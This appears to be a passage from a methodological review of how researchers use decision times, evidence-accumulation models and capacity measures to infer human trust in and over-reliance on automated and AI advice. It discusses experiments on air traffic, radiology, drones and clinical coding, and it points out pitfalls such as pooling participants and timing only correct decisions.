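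Participants had good reasons not to work that way. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting a right one. They didn't know the exact ratio, but the instructions said that the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was substantially greater. The aid was also no more accurate than they were. People might rely on an aid quite differently if it were clearly more accurate than they are, or if they had little to lose by accepting a wrong recommendation.

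Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. With the more reliable one, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, which is the process the earlier study called excitation. They also trusted it more, and it had larger effects on their choices and decision times. Again, people were slower when they correctly resisted wrong advice than they were in matching trials without an aid.

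The two studies also had different results for trust. In the first, participants' ratings of their trust in the aid, given after the last session, were not significantly correlated with the gain from right advice, the loss from wrong advice or the slowing of correct rejections. In the follow-up, people who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice reported more trust. One plausible reason is that the first study produced too little excitation for its level to vary much with people's trust. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation, regardless of how many aircraft each participant judged.

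The correlation in the follow-up supports a link between trust and a mental process better than anything in the raw times. It suggests that trust is related more to whether the advice can determine the answer than to how long the answer takes. It is still only a correlation, and people might trust an aid more because they have got into the habit of following it.

### Applications to AI advice

Researchers have since begun to fit these models to decisions about advice from AI. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly measuring how long people take to accept or reject advice. In each of two online experiments, 46 members of the public saw X-rays with the advice "fractured" or "not fractured" above them and pressed a key to agree or disagree. They saw 196 images twice, once with advice supposedly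 from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people (other participants in the first experiment, trained radiologists in the second). The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

In the first experiment, participants took 90 milliseconds longer to decide about the AI's advice than about other participants' advice. They agreed with both equally often, so a count of acceptances would have shown no difference. In the second experiment, they took 47 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice than over the radiologists'. They also agreed with the radiologists slightly more often, but only on images without a fracture.

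Van Maanen and colleagues trace the extra time to caution, whereas the standard reading would take it as a sign of distrust in the AI. They do describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. But in their fitted models, the thresholds for both agreeing and disagreeing were higher for AI advice, with no difference in how fast evidence accumulated. They also found no sign that people started out leaning less towards agreeing with the AI. Participants behaved as if they wanted to be surer before giving either answer, which is the opposite of the effect of haste in the worked example.

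The fits don't establish this very firmly. In the second experiment, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice ranged from 31% to 83% across the four combinations of answer and advice quality, where 50% would mean no evidence either way. The best-fitting models also let the thresholds depend on whether the advice was right, which participants couldn't have known before they evaluated the X-ray. Strickland and colleagues had left a similar feature out of their air-traffic model because including it would be circular.

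The same feature also complicates Van Maanen and colleagues' finding of a general readiness to agree with advice, which they report is 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the advice's source. In the second experiment, when human advice was right, the estimated distance to the "agree" threshold was 4.2 and the distance to "disagree" was 3.1. If people were generally ready to agree, the distance to "agree" should be the shorter one. The estimates may include an effect of something that happened while people were looking at the X-ray, because the model has no separate parameter for it.

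In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis from the same university, van Rossum (2025) had 74 participants judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either an AI or a human expert. In the drift diffusion model fitted to the results, advice mainly shifted the starting point. Participants started closer to agreeing with the advice when it was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. They also started closer to agreeing when they had to hurry. But when the less accurate advice came from the AI and there was enough time, they started closer to disagreeing.

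That last group is the opposite of the trusting supervisor. With z = 0.4 in the worked example, rejections would take 0.34 seconds and acceptances 1.02 seconds. This kind of distrust makes a person quick to reject advice, which would help explain why Dechant and colleagues saw some very fast answers from people with low trust in an inaccurate AI. Van Rossum's work is a student thesis and needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

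*A race to belief* (2025) found that the type of situation changed the direction and speed at which evidence moved. Participants chose between an AI and a human as an informant in 30 situations, some about knowledge and others about social matters. Evidence moved towards the AI at an average rate of 1.26 in the knowledge situations and towards the human at 0.70 in the social ones. The starting point was 0.52 in both, where 0.5 is halfway between the two choices. Participants apparently had no fixed preference for humans or machines, but formed one as they considered each situation.

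The AI's effect appeared in a different part of the decision in each of the three studies, which also gave people different tasks. Choosing an informant is a matter of preference, so anything that makes the AI attractive for that question counts as evidence. The X-ray and pattern tasks had right answers that people could judge from what was on the screen. Opinions about the AI could affect how much of that evidence people required or which answer they leaned toward at the start. A researcher looking for trust in a fitted model therefore has to say in advance which quantity trust should change in that task, and why.

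### Workload capacity as a measure of dependence

Researchers can also learn more from decision times without fitting a model of the decision. Yamani and McCarley (2016), in *Workload Capacity*, point out that when a person works with an aid, the average time reflects the influence of both. A fall in the average could mean that she has kept working at her usual pace and sometimes uses a quick answer from the aid, or that she has stopped working on the problem and just waits for the aid. They therefore compared the whole distribution of times with what the person and the aid should achieve together.

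They used two versions of the measure. The OR version assumes that the person answers as soon as either her own judgement or the aid's is ready, and the AND version assumes that she waits for both. Let F(t) be the share of cases answered by time t. In the standard definitions, H(t) is −ln(1 − F(t)), K(t) is ln F(t), and the two versions are as follows.

C_OR(t) = H_together(t) / (H_person(t) + H_aid(t))

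C_AND(t) = (K_person(t) + K_aid(t)) / K_together(t)

A value of 1 means that the pair is as fast as two independent processes would be under that rule, and a higher value means it is faster. In a hypothetical example, an operator answers 50% of cases within one second when working alone and would answer 40% if she only copied the aid. If she answered as soon as either judgement was ready, 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, would remain unanswered after one second, so she would have answered 70%. If she always waited for both, she would have answered 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

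Suppose she actually finishes 60%. C_OR is then 0.92 / 1.20, or 0.76, and C_AND is about 3.1. She is somewhat slower than someone who takes whichever judgement comes first, but far faster than someone who waits for both. If she had only copied the aid, she would have finished 40% and C_OR would be 0.42. Repeating the calculation at other time points would show whether she starts each case on her own and turns to the aid only when the case proves hard, a change of strategy that an average would hide.

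Yamani and McCarley found that the aid's diagnosis sped up people's responses and that people did not adjust their own decision times in anticipation of it. This counts against the second explanation of a fast average, at least in their task, because participants did not just wait for the aid.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version that needs only aided and unaided times and divides K(t) for unaided decisions by K(t) for aided ones. If the operator has answered 50% of cases by a given moment without the aid and 70% with it, the ratio is −0.69 / −0.36, or 1.9, so the aid has made her more efficient. If she has answered only 40% with it, the ratio is 0.76.

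Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into near-circles and near-ellipses, 1,200 times each. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50% of the time. When the aid's suggestion was right, the ratio was generally about 1, so people were no more efficient with the aid than without it. They were slower with the 50% aid than alone. However, Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, on the grounds that they weren't engaging with the task. These four may have depended on the aid most, and copying its answers could have made them fast.

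If the measure uses times alone, an operator who copies every recommendation immediately will look very efficient. *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance* addresses this by combining times with accuracy. It reanalyses a 2018 experiment by Yamani and McCarley on judging lengths, in which people had delayed their responses when the task was hard. Showing an operator the principles behind a system's advice may help her to trust it appropriately but also gives her more to process. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the measure to estimate the effect of this extra processing.

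### Where the models stop working

All these methods need far more decisions than most studies of operators collect. Strickland and colleagues recorded 2,400 decisions per person and van Maanen and colleagues 392, whereas each volunteer in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment made 18, only 6 of them in response to wrong suggestions. Six are too few even to identify the trusting supervisor by her errors, because someone who accepts 12% of wrong suggestions has about a one in six chance of accepting two or more out of six, and someone who accepts 44% has about the same chance of accepting one or none. Estimating the shape of a distribution of decision times takes many more than six observations.

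Strickland and colleagues suggest a method for studies too small to fit a model. If right advice raises accuracy, and wrong advice lowers accuracy and slows responses, inhibition is a likely explanation. The study still needs enough cases of wrong advice to average over, and decisions made without an aid for comparison.

The simple models also suit short decisions, because they assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate throughout. That is reasonable for the pairs of aircraft, which people judged in about two seconds with everything they needed in front of them. A supervisor who spends ten seconds deciding on a detour may lean towards accepting it while she studies the map, then reject it as soon as she reads one line from command. A model fitted to her decision times would average these two phases into a single rate that describes neither. It would also normally assume the same non-decision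 time for all her answers. If she opened one message immediately but watched a camera feed for three seconds before opening the next, those three seconds would be counted as thinking about her answer.

Finally, a fitted quantity describes how a person decided, not how she felt about the machine. Beliefs about how often the system is right could shift her starting point on their own, though *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) treats them as only one part of trust. An employer who penalises rejections could also shift it, since unequal penalties are a standard way to bias choices in the laboratory. An operator facing such penalties would accept quickly and reject slowly, like the trusting supervisor, even if she thought the system was dangerous. Telling her apart from someone who trusts the system would require asking her, as the researchers did with participants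 in the second air-traffic study.

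## Comparing the times of correct and incorrect decisions

A researcher with too few decisions to fit a model can still sort the decision times by outcome. An operator's average decision time doesn't show how long she takes over advice she should reject. Suppose a convoy supervisor accepts RoboLeader's 12 correct suggestions in 4 seconds each. Of the six wrong ones, she accepts three in 3 seconds each and rejects three in 9 seconds each, so her mean decision time is 4.7 seconds. A second supervisor gives the same 18 answers and has the same mean, but she takes 9 seconds over each wrong suggestion she accepts and 3 seconds over each one she rejects.

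Slowing down might help the first supervisor, who missed errors she reviewed quickly. The second missed the errors she studied longest, so she would probably gain more from practice at reading the map.

### What the time of each outcome could show

| Outcome | A fast answer could mean | A slow answer could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | She didn't check, or the case was easy | She doubted the advice and checked it |
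| Incorrect acceptance | She didn't check, or the error was persuasive | She checked but didn't find the error |
| Correct rejection | The error was obvious, or she rejects advice by habit | She noticed a conflict and resolved it |
| Incorrect rejection | She dismissed the advice | She checked but misread the evidence |

Researchers looking for complacency pay most attention to fast incorrect acceptances, but a supervisor can accept a wrong suggestion quickly even after checking. Suppose command reports that the fog has lifted, but words the message so that it seems to be about another road. She reads it, decides that it doesn't apply, and accepts the detour three seconds after the alert. Telling her to check more often wouldn't help, because she did check.

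A slow incorrect acceptance suggests that she looked for a problem and didn't find it, unless she was watching a camera feed instead. A slow correct rejection suggests that her own evidence conflicted with the advice and she took time to resolve the conflict, as participants did in the air-traffic experiments. A fast incorrect rejection suggests that she dismissed the advice. After two bad detours in a row, for example, she might reject the next one without reading it.

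In the simple drift diffusion model, even a careful supervisor takes the same average time to accept right and wrong advice, though she accepts right advice more often. Equal acceptance times therefore don't show that someone isn't evaluating the advice.

### Pooling people who work at different speeds

Researchers often combine everyone's answers before comparing the outcomes, which can create a pattern that no individual shows. Suppose operators A and B each receive six wrong recommendations. Operator A always takes 4 seconds and accepts five of them. Operator B always takes 8 seconds and accepts one.

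| | Operator A | Operator B | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5, at 4 s each | 1, at 8 s | 28 / 6 = 4.7 s |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 1, at 4 s | 5, at 8 s each | 44 / 6 = 7.3 s |

Neither operator was faster when wrong. The pooled mean time is shorter for accepting bad advice than for rejecting it because the fast operator supplied most of the acceptances and the slow one most of the rejections. The difference therefore doesn't show that answering too quickly leads people to accept bad advice. The slower operator caught more errors, but that might be because she is more experienced, so making the faster operator wait for 8 seconds might change nothing.

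Pooling operators' times can even reverse the pattern. Suppose operator A takes 5 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation and 3 seconds to reject one, while operator B takes 9 seconds to accept and 7 to reject. Each is two seconds slower when incorrect. But if A made most of the incorrect acceptances and B most of the correct rejections, the pooled means could be 5.7 seconds for incorrect acceptances and 6.3 for correct rejections.

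Real participants differ in much the same way. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, with help from an AI. In two experiments with 159 and 316 participants, those who followed wrong advice more often were quicker on average. Participants' behaviour in the first half of a session predicted how much they would over-rely on the AI in the second. Pooling such data across participants would make incorrect acceptances look fast even if each person worked at a constant speed.

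Experience can have the same effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers with different levels of experience looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Most of the incorrect acceptances in a study like this come from inexperienced readers, so the pooled time for incorrect acceptances would largely show how fast those readers work.

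The simplest remedy is to calculate the difference between outcomes for each person and then average the differences. For operators A and B, both differences are zero. A researcher can also model each answer separately:

log(time) = person + case + b₁ × accepted + b₂ × wrong + b₃ × accepted × wrong + noise

"Accepted" is 1 if the person accepted the advice and 0 otherwise, and "wrong" is 1 if the advice was wrong and 0 otherwise. The person term allows for someone who is always quick, and the case term allows for a case that slows everyone down. The sum b₁ + b₃ is the difference in log time between accepting wrong advice and rejecting it. If the sum is −0.2, people take about 18% less time to accept wrong advice than to reject it. In the example of operators A and B, the sum is zero.

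Taking the logarithm of decision times keeps a few very long ones from dominating the result. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the mean interpretation time without AI was 28.0 seconds, but the median was only 6.0. With AI, the pooled median fell to 3.0 seconds, without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. This pooled figure hides differences between readers, since one reader's median fell from 9 seconds to 3 while two others' hardly changed.

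*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows how comparing one person's answers with each other can give a different result from comparing people. Participants gave a first answer identifying each image before they saw the AI's recommendation. After controlling for how noisy the images were, each person's slower first answers were slightly less accurate than their faster ones. A slow worker may therefore catch more errors than a fast colleague even though her own slowest answers are her least accurate, probably because she spends longest on the cases she finds hard.

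Evidence accumulation models also work from single answers. In the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, evidence built up faster for agreeing when the advice was right and for disagreeing when it was wrong. The guide to these methods by Strickland and colleagues includes code for a model of automated advice.

None of these methods can make up for missing outcomes. Operator A rejected only one wrong recommendation, so her difference depends on a single answer. Someone who accepted all six would have no difference to calculate. To separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case, a study must also give some people right advice and others wrong advice on the same case.

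### Analysing only correct decisions

Some researchers time only correct decisions. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia does this in its studies of uninhabited vehicles (drones that fly, drive or sail). Participants choose one of two vehicles for a mission by comparing how long each would take to travel, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. They must weight these factors by importance and adjust them for conditions such as rain. An automated aid called the Recommender presents its choice as Plan A, and the participant selects either Plan A or Plan B.

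The group varies the aid's transparency. At the low level, the display shows how much weight the aid gave each quality. The medium level adds the aid's final scores for both vehicles. The high level also shows the calculation behind each score, so a participant can see, for instance, that the aid has left out the rain.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared medium with high transparency across 120 missions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) compared low with high transparency across 200 missions. They also told about half the participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments of 150 missions each, in which people could choose the level of transparency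 for some missions. The table compares only missions with a fixed level.

| Experiment | People | Transparency | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Mean time of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | Medium to high | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 s to 13.5 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, no confidence shown | 64 | Low to high | 85% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.9 s to 10.7 s |
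| Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence shown | 67 | Low to high | 87% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.4 s to 10.7 s (not significant) |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first | 73 | Low to high | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, second | 88 | Low to high | Higher | No significant change | Faster |

Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance only if the participant also correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* may have found no difference in time partly because participants could study the mission for six seconds before the advice appeared and timing began.

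When the group combined the results of its experiments, higher transparency led people to accept more right advice and make correct decisions faster. It didn't help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid overall.

More information doesn't always speed people up, however. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants who saw none of the aid's calculations took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision, those who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds, and those who also saw the working took 15.7 seconds. The people who saw only the scores may have been slowest because they had to redo the calculation to check them, whereas those who saw the working could spot a mistake directly.

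The results also count against using time as a measure of trust. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, higher transparency sped up correct decisions by 4.5 seconds but didn't change people's trust ratings. A more reliable aid sped up correct decisions by 2.9 seconds and raised trust from 2.30 to 3.14 on a five-point scale. A researcher who used decision time to measure trust would have concluded that transparency affected trust more than reliability did.

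Studies of how long people need to do a task properly can reasonably leave out errors, since some are guesses or slips. But studies of over-reliance need the times of incorrect decisions. In Tatasciore and colleagues' group without confidence information, about 18 of every 100 answers were wrong at low transparency and 14 at high transparency. At each level, about seven of these were incorrect acceptances. If people took 5 seconds over them, they probably paid little attention to the display, but if they took 15, they may have studied it and missed the mistake. The times of correct decisions can't show which happened.

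In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants using highly transparent aids rejected 65% of wrong advice from the more reliable aid and 76% from the less reliable one. They also made their fastest correct decisions with the more reliable aid at high transparency. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants examined this aid's information less closely, but acknowledge that participants might have looked at it without understanding it. The times of incorrect acceptances wouldn't show which explanation is right, but very fast ones would support the first.

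Leaving out errors can also remove the slowest decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues gave people 25 seconds to answer and scored a missing answer as incorrect, so the mean didn't include decisions that were unfinished when time ran out.

Correct decisions include both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues found that correct decisions were faster when the aid's recommendation was marked highly confident than when it was marked somewhat confident. But the aid was wrong in 5 of every 50 highly confident recommendations and in 20 of every 50 somewhat confident ones. At low transparency, correct rejections therefore made up about 7% of correct decisions for highly confident recommendations and 37% for somewhat confident ones.

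Suppose people always took 11 seconds to accept right advice and 13 seconds to reject wrong advice, and ignored the aid's confidence. Their mean would be 11.1 seconds for highly confident recommendations and 11.7 seconds for the others. At low transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues found means of 11.8 and 12.2 seconds. The different mix of correct acceptances and correct rejections could therefore account for the whole effect, if correct rejections are about two seconds slower. At high transparency, the effect was about one second, so correct rejections would have to be nearly four seconds slower to account for it.

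Correct rejections made up about a fifth of correct decisions at both levels of transparency, so the mix of acceptances and rejections doesn't explain the effect of transparency. Gegoff and colleagues also checked their results on 90 missions that were the same for everyone, including whether the advice was right. The effects were at least as strong, so the mix can't explain why people answered faster with the more reliable aid either.

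Outside Loft's group, Zhang and colleagues also analysed mean response times only for correct answers in their shape-sorting experiment. Leaving out errors loses the most data where automation bias is strongest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. On the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. Analysing only correct answers would exclude the errors that a study of automation bias is meant to examine, and would keep two or three of the twelve cases for a typical inexperienced radiologist and five or six for a very experienced one.

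### Longer times on wrong advice

Swaroop and colleagues mention an earlier study of doctors' notes in which people spent longer on cases with wrong AI recommendations but were less accurate on them. The original experiment supports a different explanation for most of the extra time than the obvious one, that people noticed something wrong, checked the advice and failed to find the error.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still medical students. The participants highlighted medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. "MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or medical student. Some participants had to search for every label. Others saw ten recommended labels after they highlighted a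 term, and could choose one or search for another.

People who saw ten recommended labels took a median of 2 seconds when one of the labels was correct, and 10 seconds on a set of difficult terms for which none was correct. But the algorithm had failed on terms that people also found hard. People without recommendations took 10 seconds on them too, so the wrong recommendations don't seem to have slowed anyone down.

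Accuracy shows the same pattern. People without recommendations found and correctly labelled a median of 52% of the difficult terms, compared with 49% and 48% in the two groups with recommendations. Across all terms, the three groups scored between 76% and 80%. So accuracy was low on terms with wrong recommendations mainly because those terms were difficult. The scores also count terms that a participant never highlighted, which have no labelling time, so the times and scores cover slightly different sets of cases.

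Participants did check the recommendations. They searched for another label on 82% to 85% of the difficult terms, compared with 17% of the terms for which both groups saw a correct label. They had evidently noticed that the list was inadequate, but they still had to find the right label among hundreds of thousands. The convoy supervisor's job is easier because once she recognizes that a detour is wrong, she only has to reject it to be right.

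Levy and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong recommendations more directly. For one group, they randomly removed the correct label from the list for some terms that the algorithm had handled well. People in this group searched on 73% of these terms and got an average of 53% right, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Everyone worked on the same terms, so here the recommendations did cause errors. Some people seem to have assumed that if the right label existed, the algorithm would have shown it. They reported that there was no suitable label or settled for a similar one, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. Levy and colleagues don't report how long these answers took, so it's unclear whether people settled quickly or gave up after a long search.

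In the second stage, the software had already highlighted many of the terms and filled in labels, which participants could accept with one click. When the term and label were right, participants took a median of 5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for people who started from scratch. When the label was wrong, they took an average of 5 seconds longer than people who started from scratch. This is better evidence that wrong advice slows people down, but the average includes the time people spent finding a replacement after noticing the error, and the median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels.

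Some of these acceptances look like persuasive errors. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. None of them opened the definition, which was one click away. Levy and colleagues describe such errors as snap judgements based on the label's name.

Participants also differed greatly in speed. Some accepted labels in under a second, and the quickest participants tended to make more errors. The participant with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels was one of the slowest, taking almost twice the median time. Slower participants generally did better in this stage, although in the first stage everyone did worse on the difficult terms, which took longer to decide.

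### Recent experiments with AI advice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 rarely compare all four outcomes. *World of ScoreCraft* comes close. In that study, sleep technologists classified short segments of sleep recordings with recommendations from an AI or from humans. Some recordings came from traditional equipment and others from devices that patients attached themselves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports reading times from routine screening. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether a language model's style of explanation changed how people used its predictions.

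| Study | Times compared | Result | Outcomes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World of ScoreCraft* | Wrong and right advice | 0.3 s longer on wrong advice for traditional recordings, 0.1 s for self-applied ones | Acceptances and rejections |
| *Deciphering Automation Transparency* | Correct decisions with and without recommendations | 16.1 s with, 17.4 s without | Correct acceptances and correct rejections |
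| Zhang and colleagues | Correct decisions with an unreliable aid and alone | Slower with the aid | Correct acceptances and correct rejections |
| *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI* | The AI's labels | Medians of 16 s for "normal", 30 s for unclassified, 99 s for "safety net" | All four |
| *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* | With and without AI | Medians of 3.0 s with, 6.0 s without | All four |
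| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | Types of explanation | Slowest with extreme persuasion | All four |
| *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* | With and without added concern about image | No significant difference | All four |

*World of ScoreCraft* interprets some of its results as evidence that technologists quickly dismissed wrong AI recommendations on the recordings they knew best. The time difference alone doesn't establish this, because the average time for wrong recommendations includes those the technologists accepted. If they often accepted these quickly, the average would also be short.

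The same uncertainty affects the study of persuasive explanations. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the times aren't separated by whether the AI was right. The long times under extreme persuasion could come from people who resisted a forceful argument for a wrong answer or from people who were slowly convinced by it. Slow rejections of wrong answers would support the first explanation, and slow acceptances of them would support the second. Timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word, so some people may have decided before then.

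A real change in behaviour can also leave the average decision time almost the same. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, participants who had more reason to worry about how others saw them followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. They didn't take significantly more or less time when they could revise an answer. If each extra rejection had taken 5 seconds longer, the average would still have risen by only about 0.2 seconds.

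The mammography times show the largest differences, but they are the hardest to attribute to the advice. Radiologists may have read the examinations labelled "normal" quickly because they relied on the label, or because the AI gives that label to images that are easy to read. Levy and colleagues could separate these explanations because they timed people who worked on the same terms without recommendations. The screening programme could not measure reading times in its control group.

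## Causes of fast and slow answers other than trust

A radiologist could read an image quickly because it is easy, so a quick reading doesn't show that they trusted the AI's label, even if trust always made radiologists faster. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) raise the same objection in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on research into generosity, where they argue that fast decisions aren't necessarily intuitive, even if intuitive decisions are fast.

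Bayes' rule shows how much a fast answer should change a researcher's estimate of trust. Suppose an operator's trust is high in 100 of 200 trials, and she answers fast in 80 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 100. A fast answer then raises the probability that her trust was high from 50% to about 57% (80 of 140).

P(high trust | fast) = 80 / (80 + 60) = 0.57

Before seeing the decision time, the researcher would put the chance of high trust at 50%. A fast answer raises it only to 57%, although trust has a substantial effect on speed in this example. A slow answer is better evidence and lowers the chance to 33%, because only 20 of the 60 slow answers come from high-trust trials. A fast answer would make high trust 90% likely only if no more than about 9% of the trials without high trust had fast answers.

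Collecting more answers from the same person helps less than it seems to. If the person's trust stayed the same over five trials and nothing else linked the decision times, five fast answers in a row would raise the chance of high trust to 81%. But someone who works quickly at everything will also give five fast answers, and so will someone who happens to get five easy cases.

Controlling for another cause of fast and slow answers, such as case difficulty, can make decision times more informative about trust, for example when half the trials at each level of trust involve easy cases and half involve hard ones.

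| | Fast when trust is high | Fast when trust is lower | Chance of high trust after a fast answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Hard cases | 65% | 30% | 68% |
| All cases together | 80% | 60% | 57% |

Nearly everyone answers easy cases quickly, so a fast answer to one is almost no evidence of trust. On hard cases, a fast answer is stronger evidence of trust than the estimate pooled across easy and hard cases suggests.

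The faster of two answers may still be slow enough for deliberate thought, a point that *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, credits to Myrseth and Wollbrant. For example, a convoy supervisor who accepts a detour in six seconds, when her colleague takes nine, has still had time to read a message from command.

### Agreement with one's own view

Some economists and psychologists who timed people's decisions to share or keep money took the faster choice to be the intuitive one. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) offers a simpler explanation, that people choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally.

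In one experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. This difference may reflect how strongly people preferred the options they chose, rather than selfishness being intuitive. People chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the more often someone did so, the faster their selfish choices were compared with their generous ones. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued money for the stranger, and from that how strongly they preferred each option they chose. Among choices with equally strong preferences, the researchers found no difference in time between selfish and generous ones.

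Krajbich and colleagues also showed that a researcher can create a difference in decision times by selecting trials. In another experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. They took the immediate $25 in 53% of trials, and their times for the two answers didn't differ significantly. The researchers then kept only 140 of each person's 216 trials, selected to make the immediate money more attractive. In these trials, people chose the immediate money 68% of the time and were significantly faster when they did (1.15 seconds versus 1.26).

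Their third experiment is the strongest evidence because it changed the payoffs directly rather than relying on estimated preferences. Each of 175 people decided how much of 40 units of money to contribute to a group of four. Each unit contributed paid every member, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units.

| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
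|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% (not significant) |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Selfish people decided faster when contributing cost a lot, and generous people decided faster when it cost little. A researcher who ran only one version of the experiment would have reached a firm conclusion about human nature that another version would have contradicted.

Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, attribute slow choices to conflict between motives. In their first three studies, people who contributed a middling amount took longer than those who were extremely selfish or extremely cooperative. Making people feel more conflicted slowed their decisions and made middling contributions more common. Encouraging people to use their intuition increased cooperation but did not change how conflicted they felt. Conflict and reflection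 therefore seem to be separate, and decision times mainly followed conflict.

Other data fit this account. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* combines results from 5,232 people. Slower decisions were more cooperative among people who generally put their own payoff first, while faster decisions were more cooperative among those who cared more about others.

Decisions about advice can work the same way, with "accept" and "reject" in place of "keep" and "share". Suppose a supervisor ignores RoboLeader's recommendations and judges each detour using only the map and messages from command. She takes 3 seconds when the evidence clearly supports or opposes the detour. Close calls take her 7 seconds, and she accepts half of them.

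| 100 suggestions | Mean time to accept | Mean time to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clearly good, 20 close, 10 clearly bad | 3.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 40 clearly good, 20 close, 40 clearly bad | 3.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 10 clearly good, 20 close, 70 clearly bad | 5.0 s | 3.5 s |

Her trust doesn't affect any of these answers, yet she accepts recommendations faster than she rejects them in the first row and more slowly in the last. Most experiments resemble the first row, because researchers usually test aids that are right more often than wrong. They should therefore expect acceptances to be faster than rejections even among people who ignore the aid.

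AI advice can have little effect on people's estimates when it agrees with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate, from 160 photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. Participants could revise each estimate after seeing a message from an "AI Assistant" that the person was more likely over or under 21. When they were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When their estimates were 10% or lower and the message was "More likely Over 21", they rose by 29 points. Overall, people left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of rounds.

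Someone who is 95% sure of her answer and sees the AI agree has little reason to think further. In an accept-or-reject task she would probably accept at once, and a researcher using the standard reading of decision time would record high trust. To control for this, the researcher can ask how sure she is before the advice appears and compare times only between cases where people were equally sure. Asking only for a yes-or-no answer is too coarse, because it treats someone who is 51% sure the same as someone who is 99% sure.

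Asking operators for an answer before they see the advice changes the task, so the researcher may prefer to have other people judge the same cases without advice, as Levy and colleagues did with clinical notes. The times of these other judges show which cases are slow even without advice, but not whether a particular operator already agreed with the advice.

### Time pressure

Deadlines make people answer sooner, however much they trust the system. They can also make people follow its recommendations more often, so an operator under time pressure may appear trusting in both decision time and agreement rate.

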